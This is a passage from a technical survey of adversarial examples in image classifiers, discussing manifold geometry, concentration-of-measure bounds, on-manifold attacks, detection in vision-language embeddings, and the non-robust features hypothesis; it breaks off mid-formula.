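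The balls around the training examples also miss most of the tube. At codimension 500, over 99% of the volume of a tube around a flat manifold lies more than 0.99ε from the manifold. A ball of radius ε around a training example contains such a point only if the point is almost directly "above" the example, with a sideways offset of less than 0.14ε. For n training examples on a k-dimensional manifold M, the balls cover at most the fraction

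$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d-k}{2}+1\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac d2+1\right)}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^k\,n}{\mathrm{vol}(M)}$$

of the tube's volume, where Γ is the extension of the factorial to fractions. Take two 20 × 20 squares in a 502-dimensional space. A grid of 450 examples puts every point on the squares within distance 1 of an example, but balls of radius 1 around those examples fill at most 0.7% of the tube of radius 1. Covering the whole tube would take at least 64,000 examples.

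Real networks do not behave arbitrarily outside the balls, so the theorem alone does not show that adversarial training fails. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested whether it does by training networks on the 450-example grid against PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 1, then attacking test points midway between the examples. Attacks succeeded at distances below 1, and the distance they needed shrank as the codimension rose. Training on 6,498 examples improved robustness, but a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 examples did better and made no errors.

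They also trained ordinary networks on two concentric circles and added more and more coordinates that were zero for every example. The circles stayed the same, but the networks became steadily less robust. The subspace argument predicts this because each added coordinate brings weights that training does not change.

The comparison on MNIST is weaker evidence. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, nearest neighbours classified 78% of perturbed digits correctly, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified none correctly. But the attack targeted the network rather than nearest neighbours. At that limit an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey image, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy of 78%. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed an attack for nearest neighbours, it succeeded, though the perturbed digits began to look like the target class.

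As further evidence, they report the angle between adversarial perturbations and the directions perpendicular to the circles. The table compares their results for a single-step gradient attack with the shares expected for random directions.

| Codimension | Attack within 10° of perpendicular | Random direction within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

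The angle between an attack and the manifold gives little evidence about whether networks are especially weak off the manifold. At high codimension, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the manifold, and at codimension 500 the attack is perpendicular less often than a random direction would be. At codimension 1, the perpendicular direction runs along the radius, which is also the direction of the other circle. Better evidence is that networks lose robustness when only empty coordinates are added.

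### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how training might bring a boundary close to a whole manifold. They picture the manifold as a flat horizontal sheet, with the untrained network's boundary above it in some places and below it in others. Where the boundary is above the sheet, examples of one class are on the wrong side, and training pushes the boundary down towards them. Examples of the other class are already on the right side and need no correction. Where the boundary is below the sheet, training pulls it up. Every correction moves the boundary towards the sheet, so the two are soon close together. Shamir and colleagues call this the clinging phase.

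In the slower dimpling phase that follows, the boundary develops shallow bulges that pass below the examples of one class and above those of the other. If the score changes steeply in the vertical direction, even shallow bulges are enough for the classifier to label the examples confidently, but the steepness also means that each image has an adversarial example a short distance above or below it.

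The model makes several predictions:

- Perturbations should be roughly perpendicular to the manifold and look like noise, since they do not move the image towards real images of the other class.
- Adversarial training should deepen the dimples. The shortest route across the boundary should then run partly along the manifold, and perturbations should begin to resemble the target class.
- Robust networks should be harder to train and less accurate, because deeper dimples need sharper bends between neighbouring examples of different classes.

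Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in a two-layer network trained on points along a line in the plane, and again on points in a flat sheet in three dimensions. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell quickly in the first few epochs, or passes through the training data, and then fluctuated without falling further. The result fits the model, but the untrained network's boundary was already close to the images, and an average distance cannot show whether the boundary follows the shape of the manifold.

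To separate on-manifold from off-manifold attacks, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and then reconstructs it. Nudging each of the k numbers gives k directions in image space, which approximate the directions along the manifold. They then ran PGD with every step projected either onto these directions or onto the rest. The off-manifold attack needed only 1% to 3% more distance than an unrestricted one. The on-manifold attack needed several times more:

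| Images | Pixel values n | Autoencoder dimension k | On-manifold distance, relative to unrestricted | √(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, two classes | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The last column suggests that the gap may simply arise because the on-manifold attack has fewer directions available. Fawzi and colleagues showed that an attacker restricted to k random directions out of n needs about √(n/k) times the minimum distance to cross a flat boundary. The on-manifold attack needed more than this only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and ImageNet, the networks were more sensitive along the autoencoder's directions than along an equal number of random ones.

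The angles show the same thing. Shamir and colleagues divided each perturbation's length by the length of its on-manifold part and got averages of 3.68, 5.59 and 5.5 for the three datasets. Random vectors would give about 7, 4.9 and 6.5. They suggest that MNIST's average of 3.68 is so far below the random value because even a linear classifier does well on MNIST. They also stress that the on-manifold part produced only 2% to 8% of the perturbation's effect on the scores. But a linear score would give similar figures, since a component with a fifth of the gradient's length contributes a twenty-fifth of the effect. The results support the claim that most of the vulnerability is off the manifold, where most of the directions are, but they don't show that training makes networks unusually steep there.

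The autoencoders are also too inaccurate to locate the manifold at the scale of the perturbations. The unrestricted perturbations averaged about 0.30 in length on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet, while the reported average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet. The mean squared errors in the same paper imply smaller distances, about 0.55 and 3.9, but these are still larger than the perturbations. The method therefore relies on the manifold running in nearly the same direction at an image and at its reconstruction.

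The pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10 are more persuasive. On-manifold attacks turned a 7 into a 9 by adding a loop and a plane into a bird by reshaping its wings, while off-manifold attacks added faint noise. On-manifold failures may be a separate problem, closer to ordinary mistakes on new images.

### Why would off-manifold failures transfer?

Shamir and colleagues name transfer between networks as the main problem their model leaves open. Transfer is even harder to explain if the weakness comes from leftover initial weights. Suppose two linear classifiers like the earlier one each have 10,000 untouched weights set to 0.1 or −0.1 at random. A perturbation of length 0.3 along the untouched weights of one classifier shifts its score by 3. It typically shifts the other classifier's score by only about 0.03, because the two sets of weights are nearly orthogonal. Such perturbations should almost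 never transfer, yet the ones Szegedy and colleagues made often did. The networks must share some of their weakness, and the most likely source is the training data. It could be the shape of the manifold, or patterns in the images that predict the label but that people don't notice.

Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, develop the explanation based on the manifold's shape. They model a two-class network as a product of two factors:

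$$f(x)=\frac{d(x,B)-d(x,A)}{d(x,B)+d(x,A)}\cdot\frac{r-d(x,G)}{r+d(x,G)}$$

Here d(x, S) is the distance from x to the nearest point of a set S. A and B are the regions of the manifold that the network has learned to assign to each class, and G is its approximation of the manifold's shape. The left factor gives the label. The right factor becomes negative when x is farther than r from G, which reverses the label. Two networks with similar versions of G will therefore share off-manifold adversarial examples, even if one has learned A and B badly.

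This would explain why attacks built on an inaccurate network can still fool an accurate one. But the formula assumes the reversal, which is what needs explaining. Chen and Liu show that ReLU networks can approximate functions of this kind, but not that training produces them. Their account also differs from the dimpled manifold model, in which the label depends on which side of the manifold an input is on, not on how far away it is.

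### Off-manifold motion in vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP turn images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the embeddings of clean images with those of images perturbed by up to 8/255 per pixel value. In one version of CLIP, the perturbed embeddings had more of their length in directions that clean embeddings rarely use, and they lay farther from the ten-dimensional subspace that best fits the clean ones.

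The difference was large enough to detect attacks. One detector measures the average distance from an embedding to its ten nearest clean neighbours. For this version of CLIP, that distance was larger for a perturbed image than for a clean one at least 99.6% of the time on five classification datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

This result is partly due to the attack, which deliberately displaced the image embedding. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attacked the combined image-and-text embedding of another model, ALBEF, the detector scored only 54.8% on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. Attacks designed to evade the detector as well as fool the model reduced its score on Flickr30k from 99.99% to 67.8% for CLIP, and from 99.75% to 51.4% for ALBEF. A detector based on local intrinsic dimension did better on another collection, COCO, scoring at least 83.8% against attacks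 designed to evade it. If the evasive attacks still fool the models, large off-manifold motion in the embedding is common but not necessary for fooling them.

In principle, an image whose embedding lies off the embedding manifold must also lie off the image manifold, because the encoder maps every realistic image to a point on the embedding manifold. In practice, researchers measure distance from a sample of clean embeddings, and an unusual but genuine photograph may also be far from that sample. A steep encoder can also turn a tiny departure from the image manifold into a large move in the embedding, so the size of the move doesn't show how unrealistic the image is.

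A perturbed image can be off the image manifold even if its embedding lies among those of clean images, because an encoder compresses its input and can map a realistic image and an unrealistic one to the same embedding.

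## Can misclassified neighbours also lie on the data manifold, and are they unavoidable?

A classifier might be weak off the data manifold and still be reliable on it. Checking this takes data with an exactly known manifold, and Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, made such data from two spheres. (Other papers cite the work as *Adversarial Spheres*.)

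### Errors on two spheres

Every input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. An input's distance from the centre determines its sphere, so no input is ambiguous and a perfect classifier exists.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere, so we can be 95% confident that its error rate on either sphere was below about 3 in 10 million.

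The search for errors on the manifold used PGD, rescaling the point to its original length after every step. This keeps the point on its own sphere, so its true label cannot change. The search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors, although some may have existed.

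A simpler model shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors near almost every point. Gilmer and colleagues built a "quadratic network", whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. After a rotation of the axes, its label depends on whether

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2$$

is above or below 1, where the zᵢ are the input's coordinates and the αᵢ are learned. The network is perfect if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. Training on 50 million points produced a perfect network. Training on one million produced one with well over half its coefficients outside the range, and yet its estimated error rate was no more than 10⁻¹¹.

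The wrong coefficients average out. Suppose half of them are 1.1 and half are 0.5, so that all 500 are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length in each group, so the sum is about 0.8 and the point is classified correctly. A point is misclassified only if more than five-sixths of its squared length is in the 1.1 group, which is true of fewer than one random point in 10³². But an attacker can reach a misclassified point by moving a typical point a distance of 0.36 along the sphere.

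Ordinary training can move a network away from a perfect solution. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network with all its coefficients in the range required for perfect classification, then trained it. The average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples.

### Why rare errors are close to almost everything

Let E be the set of misclassified points on the inner sphere, and let μ be the share of the sphere that E covers. An isoperimetric inequality limits how far the average point can be from E. Among sets of a given size on a sphere, a cap (the part of the surface on one side of a flat cut) grows least when expanded by a fixed distance. So for any distance t, the points within t of E cover at least as much of the sphere as the points within t of a cap of the same size as E.

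The mean distance to E is

$$d(E)=\int_0^\infty P\big(\text{dist}(x,E)>t\big)\,dt.$$

A cap makes the probability inside the integral as large as possible for every t, so it also gives the largest possible mean distance.

It remains to find where the cap begins. One coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. If the cap consists of the points whose first coordinate is above h, it covers a share μ ≈ 1 − Φ(h√n) of the sphere. Most points have a first coordinate close to zero and are therefore about h from the cap. Solving for h gives, approximately,

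$$d(E)\le\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

With an error rate of one in a million and n = 500, this limit is 4.75/√500, or about 0.21. An error rate of 1% gives 0.10, so making 10,000 times fewer errors only about doubles the distance limit. At one error in a trillion, the limit is only 0.31.

Low-dimensional intuition is misleading here. On an ordinary globe, a cap that covers 1% of the surface ends about 11° from its pole, and the average point is almost 80° from the cap's edge. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% ends within 6° of the equator, and nearly all points lie close to the equator. The formula resembles the relation between distance and errors in Gaussian noise, but it applies to errors on clean inputs and holds for error sets of any shape.

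To see how close trained networks come to the limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 of them, using three architectures and five amounts of data. The largest had eight layers and 29 million parameters. At every stage of training where they could measure an error rate, the mean distance to the nearest error was close to the greatest distance that rate allows. On this dataset, then, increasing the mean distance substantially requires a much lower error rate.

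The bound applies only to classifiers that make errors, and the perfect quadratic network made none, so the bound does not show that adversarial examples are unavoidable. It also does not carry over to MNIST, because MNIST images vary a great deal in a few directions and hardly at all in most, whereas a sphere is the same in every direction. Gilmer and colleagues cut off 1% of the MNIST images with a flat boundary across the direction of greatest variation. The mean distance from an image to the cut-off region was 6.59. The mean distance to the nearest error found was 1.3 for a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, and about 5.0 for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which made twice as many errors. These last two figures come from searches, so the true distances may be shorter. An MNIST classifier could therefore be far more robust than the first network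 without being any more accurate.

### Theorems for broader kinds of data

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replace the spheres with a generative model. They assume that a function g produces every image from a list of d independent normal random numbers, called the latent vector. Suppose that g never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, and that no label covers more than half of the images. Write r for the distance from a generated image to the nearest generated image with a different label. Then for any classifier,

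$$P(r\le\eta)\ge1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

At η = 2L, this covers at least 83% of images. The latent vector has length about √d. If the images are about that long too and L is about 1, then with d = 10,000, changing an image by 2% of its length is enough to alter the label for most images. The altered image is also on the manifold, because g generates it too.

They also show that leaving the manifold need not make a classifier much easier to attack. Any classifier can be modified to give each input the label it originally gave the nearest point on the manifold. If an attacker moves an image a distance t, the nearest manifold point is at most t from the result, and so at most 2t from the original image. The attacker must therefore move the image at least half as far as an on-manifold attack on the original classifier would require. Someone who knew the manifold exactly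 could thus repair most of the off-manifold weakness, but the limit on robustness within the manifold would remain.

Real classifiers fall far short of this limit. Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generator with a 100-number latent vector to CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. With that estimate, the theorem guarantees that a change of at most 10% of an image's length can alter the label of at least a quarter of the images. For an image of length 28, that is 2.8, more than five times the ℓ2 change usually allowed. Much smaller changes were enough to alter the labels of a quarter of the images on the networks they tested, and the table gives these changes as a share of image length.

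| CIFAR-10 classifier | On the generator's manifold | Any direction |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for all classifiers | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.83% | 0.20% |

So smooth generation cannot be the reason why an ordinary network fails under a change of 0.02%.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do without a generator. They treat images as points in the cube of all possible pixel values and assume only that each class has a bounded probability density. Let U be the greatest density of a class, relative to images chosen uniformly at random. If the classifier gives that class's label to no more than half of the cube, then a random image from the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

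$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

For uniformly random images, U = 1, and at the usual limit of 0.5 the probability is at least 93%. U is larger for photographs, which are not uniformly distributed. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image kept to half of its range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 18, which is most of the length of a typical image. If the images lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each pixel, which makes the density finite, but it is still enormous when the noise is small. At the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the formula gives no guarantee even for uniformly random images.

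They also prove that adding pixels does not by itself make classifiers easier to fool. Replacing every pixel of a digit with a b × b block of identical pixels makes both the image and the smallest perturbation that fools any possible classifier exactly b times longer, so their ratio stays the same. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's experiment on enlarged digits. CIFAR-10 images and digits enlarged to 56 × 56 have nearly the same number of values, but CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class more thinly over the cube.

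*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument from spheres to any "concentrated" space, where most points are close to every set that contains at least half the probability. If a classifier has an error rate of, say, 1%, a short expansion of the error set must cover half the space. Otherwise, the points left out would contain more than half the probability and all be far from the errors, which concentration rules out. A second short expansion then covers nearly all the points.

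If the 3,072 values in an image were independent and uniform, a bound that Shafahi and colleagues use would imply that changing at most about 170 of them could move 99% of images into an error set containing 1% of images. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images are concentrated in this way. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes later attempts to estimate this concentration from datasets.

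These theorems use different definitions of failure, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explicitly notes. Mahloujifar and colleagues count a perturbed input only if its new label is wrong, so their theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier. Fawzi and colleagues count any change of label, and Shafahi and colleagues count any label other than the original one, even if the perturbed image really belongs to another class. Both groups' theorems therefore also apply to the true labelling. If their premises held for photographs with a small enough distance, most pictures of cats would be a small change away from a picture that people would see as something else. Fawzi and colleagues use the same reasoning to conclude that if human vision resists small perturbations, no smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space can describe natural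 images.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) applies isoperimetry to convolutional networks with random weights. The result requires no assumptions about photographs, but we can infer little from it about trained networks.

### Do robust classifiers exist for real images?

The premise that data are spread thinly over the input space is false for photographs, and it must be false for a robust classifier to exist. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if some classifier is robust, at least one class must have most of its probability in a very small part of the space.

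A volume argument explains why. Let S be the images of a class that have no adversarial example within ε. The ε-balls around these images must fit inside the region with that class's label. In high dimensions, expanding a set even slightly multiplies its volume enormously, so S must have a tiny volume. If all inputs lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, S can fill at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume. For CIFAR-10 and the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, S could fill only about 10⁻²⁴ of a ball just large enough to hold every perturbed image. Low-dimensional data easily stay within this volume limit.

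For a robust classifier to exist, the classes must also be well separated, as well as having small volume. Two parallel sheets have no volume, but if they belong to different classes and are 0.001 apart, no classifier can be robust at a distance of 0.01. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in four image collections, using the ℓ∞ norm. The collections include SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which has images from a subset of ImageNet's classes.

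| Images | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every case the separation is more than twice the usual ε, so the ε-balls around images of different classes do not overlap.

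Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust up to distance r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class, and the proof is nearly the same as the one for nearest neighbours on well-sampled manifolds. On CIFAR-10, the classes are at least 0.212 apart, so r is about 27/255, more than three times the usual perturbation limit. The paper also cites others who calculated that perturbations of the usual size force no errors on these datasets.

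These measurements cover only the images in the collections, and the smallest distance between classes can shrink but not grow as more images are added. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that very close pairs must be rare because none turned up in the test sets. Two images are at least 0.212 apart under ℓ∞ if any one pixel value differs by that much, which is a weak requirement for unrelated photographs. Their classifier also requires access to every possible image of each class. With only a sample, a test image of a cat may be far from the nearest dog and still farther from the nearest cat.

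The other reason to think robust classifiers exist is that people recognise images despite changes that ruin a network's accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) treats human vision as proof. This argument is persuasive for perturbations too faint to see, but it has two weaknesses. First, people supply the true labels, so they are right more or less by definition. Second, nobody can run PGD on a brain, so human vision has never been tested with the kind of search that finds networks' errors.

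Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not be able to find it. A theorem in the same paper concerns a family of data distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. The sign of one coordinate always determines the label, so a simple learning algorithm achieves 100% ordinary accuracy on all of them. But this does not guarantee that any algorithm can learn the robust classifier from the data. Yang and colleagues also attribute the problem to training. The methods that produced the most robust networks in their experiments did much better on training images than on test images, both with and without attacks. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods.

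### Searching for failures among realistic images

For photographs and handwriting, nobody has a formula for the manifold, so researchers search the outputs of a generative model instead. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, trained a separate model for each class. An encoder turns an image x into a latent vector z of ten numbers, and a decoder turns such a vector back into an image. The search looks for a change ζ to the latent vector that solves

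$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f(\text{dec}(z+\zeta)),y\big),$$

with η = 0.3. The gradient passes through the classifier and then the decoder, so PGD works as usual except that it moves the ten latent numbers instead of the pixels. Since the decoder has learned only one class, its output should still belong to that class.

Stutz and colleagues found misclassified images this way on all their datasets, though these were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes made visual sense, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. They got similar results on FONTS, an artificial dataset they made by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating letters from 1,000 typefaces. They knew the manifold of this dataset exactly, so imperfections in a learned model of it cannot explain the failures there.

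They also measured how far ordinary adversarial examples are from the manifold. For each adversarial example on FONTS, they searched for the closest image that the known process could produce, and it was almost always the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation. On EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold near each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours and found a similar result.

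Ordinary attacks therefore leave the manifold, but random perturbations would leave it almost as much, as in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments. A random perturbation of a 784-pixel image keeps about 97% of its length after we remove its component along 50 directions.

Stutz and colleagues also argue that robustness on the manifold is "essentially generalization", meaning accuracy on new data. An on-manifold adversarial example is a realistic image that the network misclassifies, and so is a test error. To test this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. On-manifold attacks succeeded less often as test error fell. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where their generative models were less accurate. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed with test error, except for adversarially trained networks.

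Training with on-manifold adversarial examples improved test accuracy a lot on FONTS, less on EMNIST and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST. This is good evidence that on-manifold robustness and test accuracy are connected.

On the spheres, however, a network with no errors on 20 million test points still had errors on the manifold near almost every point, so test accuracy and on-manifold robustness are not the same quantity. I think the difference comes largely from dimension. In a latent space of normal random numbers, if the error rate is 1%, the mean distance to the nearest error is at most 2.33, whatever the number of dimensions. That is about three quarters of the length of a typical latent vector in ten dimensions (3.2), but only about a tenth in 500 (22). With ten latent numbers and η = 0.3, the search can move at most 0.95. If the errors made up 1% of the space and lay as far away as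 possible, at most about 8% of inputs would be within reach. Better test accuracy can therefore bring real on-manifold robustness in a low-dimensional latent space, but it brings very little on a high-dimensional manifold. Estimates for real images range from about ten dimensions to over 150, so it is unclear which case they resemble.

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran similar latent searches and compared them with ordinary PGD. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

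| Images | Training | Under ordinary PGD | Under latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, on pixels | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, on latent vectors | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, on pixels | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, on latent vectors | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
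| ImageNet | Adversarial, on pixels | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial, on latent vectors | 0.03% | 27.53% |

Protection against one kind of attack gave little protection against the other. Training on both kinds at once gave about 96% accuracy under either attack on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it gave 49.77% under ordinary PGD and 28.54% under latent PGD.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger, but for ordinary training their figures support this only on CIFAR-10. The comparison is also uneven, because the latent search has no limit on how much the pixels change. A network that resists pixel changes of up to 8/255 may not resist the larger changes that the decoder can make.

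Their second method does limit the change, by running PGD with an ℓ2 limit along only the directions in which each class's training images vary most. Attacks restricted to the 500 directions of greatest variation cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from about 92% to 12%, and attacks restricted to the 500 directions of least variation cut it to 22%. Shamir and colleagues had found that on-manifold attacks need several times more distance, but they compared 128 directions on the manifold with nearly 3,000 off it. With equal numbers of directions, the network was somewhat more sensitive along the directions of greatest variation and very weak in both cases. For an adversarially trained network, the two accuracies were 58.74% and 66.43% with 1,000 directions each, but the paper's text and the heading above it contradict each other about which attack was stronger.

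### Why natural images do not settle the question

Five hundred directions are far more than any estimate of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension, and moving in a straight line along them does not necessarily lead to a realistic photograph. A generative model follows the curves of the manifold better, but it can leave out realistic images, and then the search misses any failures among them. It can also produce images that no camera would, and failures on those are really off-manifold. Stutz and colleagues report that some of their altered letters had irregular shapes and that most of their altered faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, were not very realistic.

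The true label of an on-manifold adversarial example is also uncertain. The example must still belong to its original class, but for natural images the only automatic check is that the decoder for that class produced it. If the decoder for 4s generates a few images that look like 9s, a classifier that labels one of them "9" is correct.

Failing to find on-manifold errors does little to show that none exist. In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) distinguishes how much of the data lies within a given distance of the decision boundary from whether a particular search can get from the data to the boundary using the information available along its path. Experiments tend to mix the two. The theory is purely mathematical, but the distinction applies to these experiments. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold failures harder to obtain, which could mean that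 such failures are rarer or that PGD works less well through a decoder.

It is doubtful that natural images have a sharp manifold at very small distances. On a 0-to-1 scale, rounding the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture to the 255 steps of an ordinary image file typically moves it by about 0.44. Shamir and colleagues fooled ImageNet networks with perturbations of average length 0.15. If they used the same scale, rounding moves a photograph about three times as far from any infinitely thin manifold as the attack does, and the network still recognises the rounded photograph.

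## Do networks respond to patterns in the data, or do their class regions fill input space?

An adversarial perturbation might fool a network by moving the image into a region of input space the network never learned to handle. It might also add a pattern that the network has learned to use because it correlates with the wrong class in real photographs, though it is too faint for people to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued for the second explanation, which became widely accepted. Later work has narrowed that explanation and proposed alternatives.

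### Patterns too faint to see

Ilyas and colleagues call any function f that turns an input into a number a feature, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Take two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for every input:

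$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, suppose that 1,000 pixel values are, on average, 0.005 above their overall mean in pictures of cats and 0.005 below it in pictures of dogs, and that each varies independently with standard deviation 0.05. A single value is weak evidence of the class, but the average of all 1,000 identifies it correctly about 99.9% of the time. Lowering each value by 0.01, less than three of the 255 steps in an image file, turns a typical cat's average into a typical dog's. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not penalize a network for using such a pattern.

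To find out whether real images contain patterns like this, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they picked a class t, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list, so that every frog got "horse".
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign class t to the image, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.
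4. They labelled the perturbed image t. A person would see a photograph of a frog with the wrong label.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They also did this on Restricted ImageNet with a limit of 3. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 version in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

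| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random class | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because there the visible objects point consistently to the wrong answer. A network that had learned to call everything frog-shaped a horse would get nearly every clean photograph wrong. To score 43.7%, the new network must have taken many of its answers from the perturbations, and the patterns in those perturbations must also occur in real photographs of horses. (With random labels, the perturbations may add slight visible hints about the class, and these can account for a small part of the 63.3%.)

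This result counts against the idea that strong boundary tilts come only from overfitting. A pattern that merely helped the first network memorise its training images would not help a second network on new photographs. The result also complicates the division into on-manifold and off-manifold failures. An image of a frog that carries a horse's faint pattern is presumably off the manifold, since real frogs don't have that pattern. But real horses do, so an image can leave the manifold along a direction that is present in the data.

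In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the faint patterns instead. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, altered an unrelated image until it produced the same response in the network's last hidden layer as the training image did. They gave the altered image the training image's label. The new training set therefore contained mainly the features that the adversarially trained network used. A network trained on this set in the ordinary way reached 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.85% under attack at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Under the same attack, a network trained in the ordinary way on the original images scored 0%, and the adversarially trained network scored 70.9%. Changing only the data therefore gave some robustness, though much less than adversarial training.

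### Failures that other networks share, and failures that they don't

Two networks trained on the same kind of photographs will probably learn many of the same faint patterns, and a perturbation that uses those patterns will fool both. This explains transfer simply, which leftover initial weights cannot do. To test the explanation, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. But five architectures is a small sample, and similarity to a ResNet-50 could raise both results for other reasons.

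Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial examples are defects of one classifier and carry no such pattern. His method adds a second aim to the search. It looks for a perturbation that minimises

$$L(f,\,x+\delta,\,t)+L(F,\,x+\delta,\,y),$$

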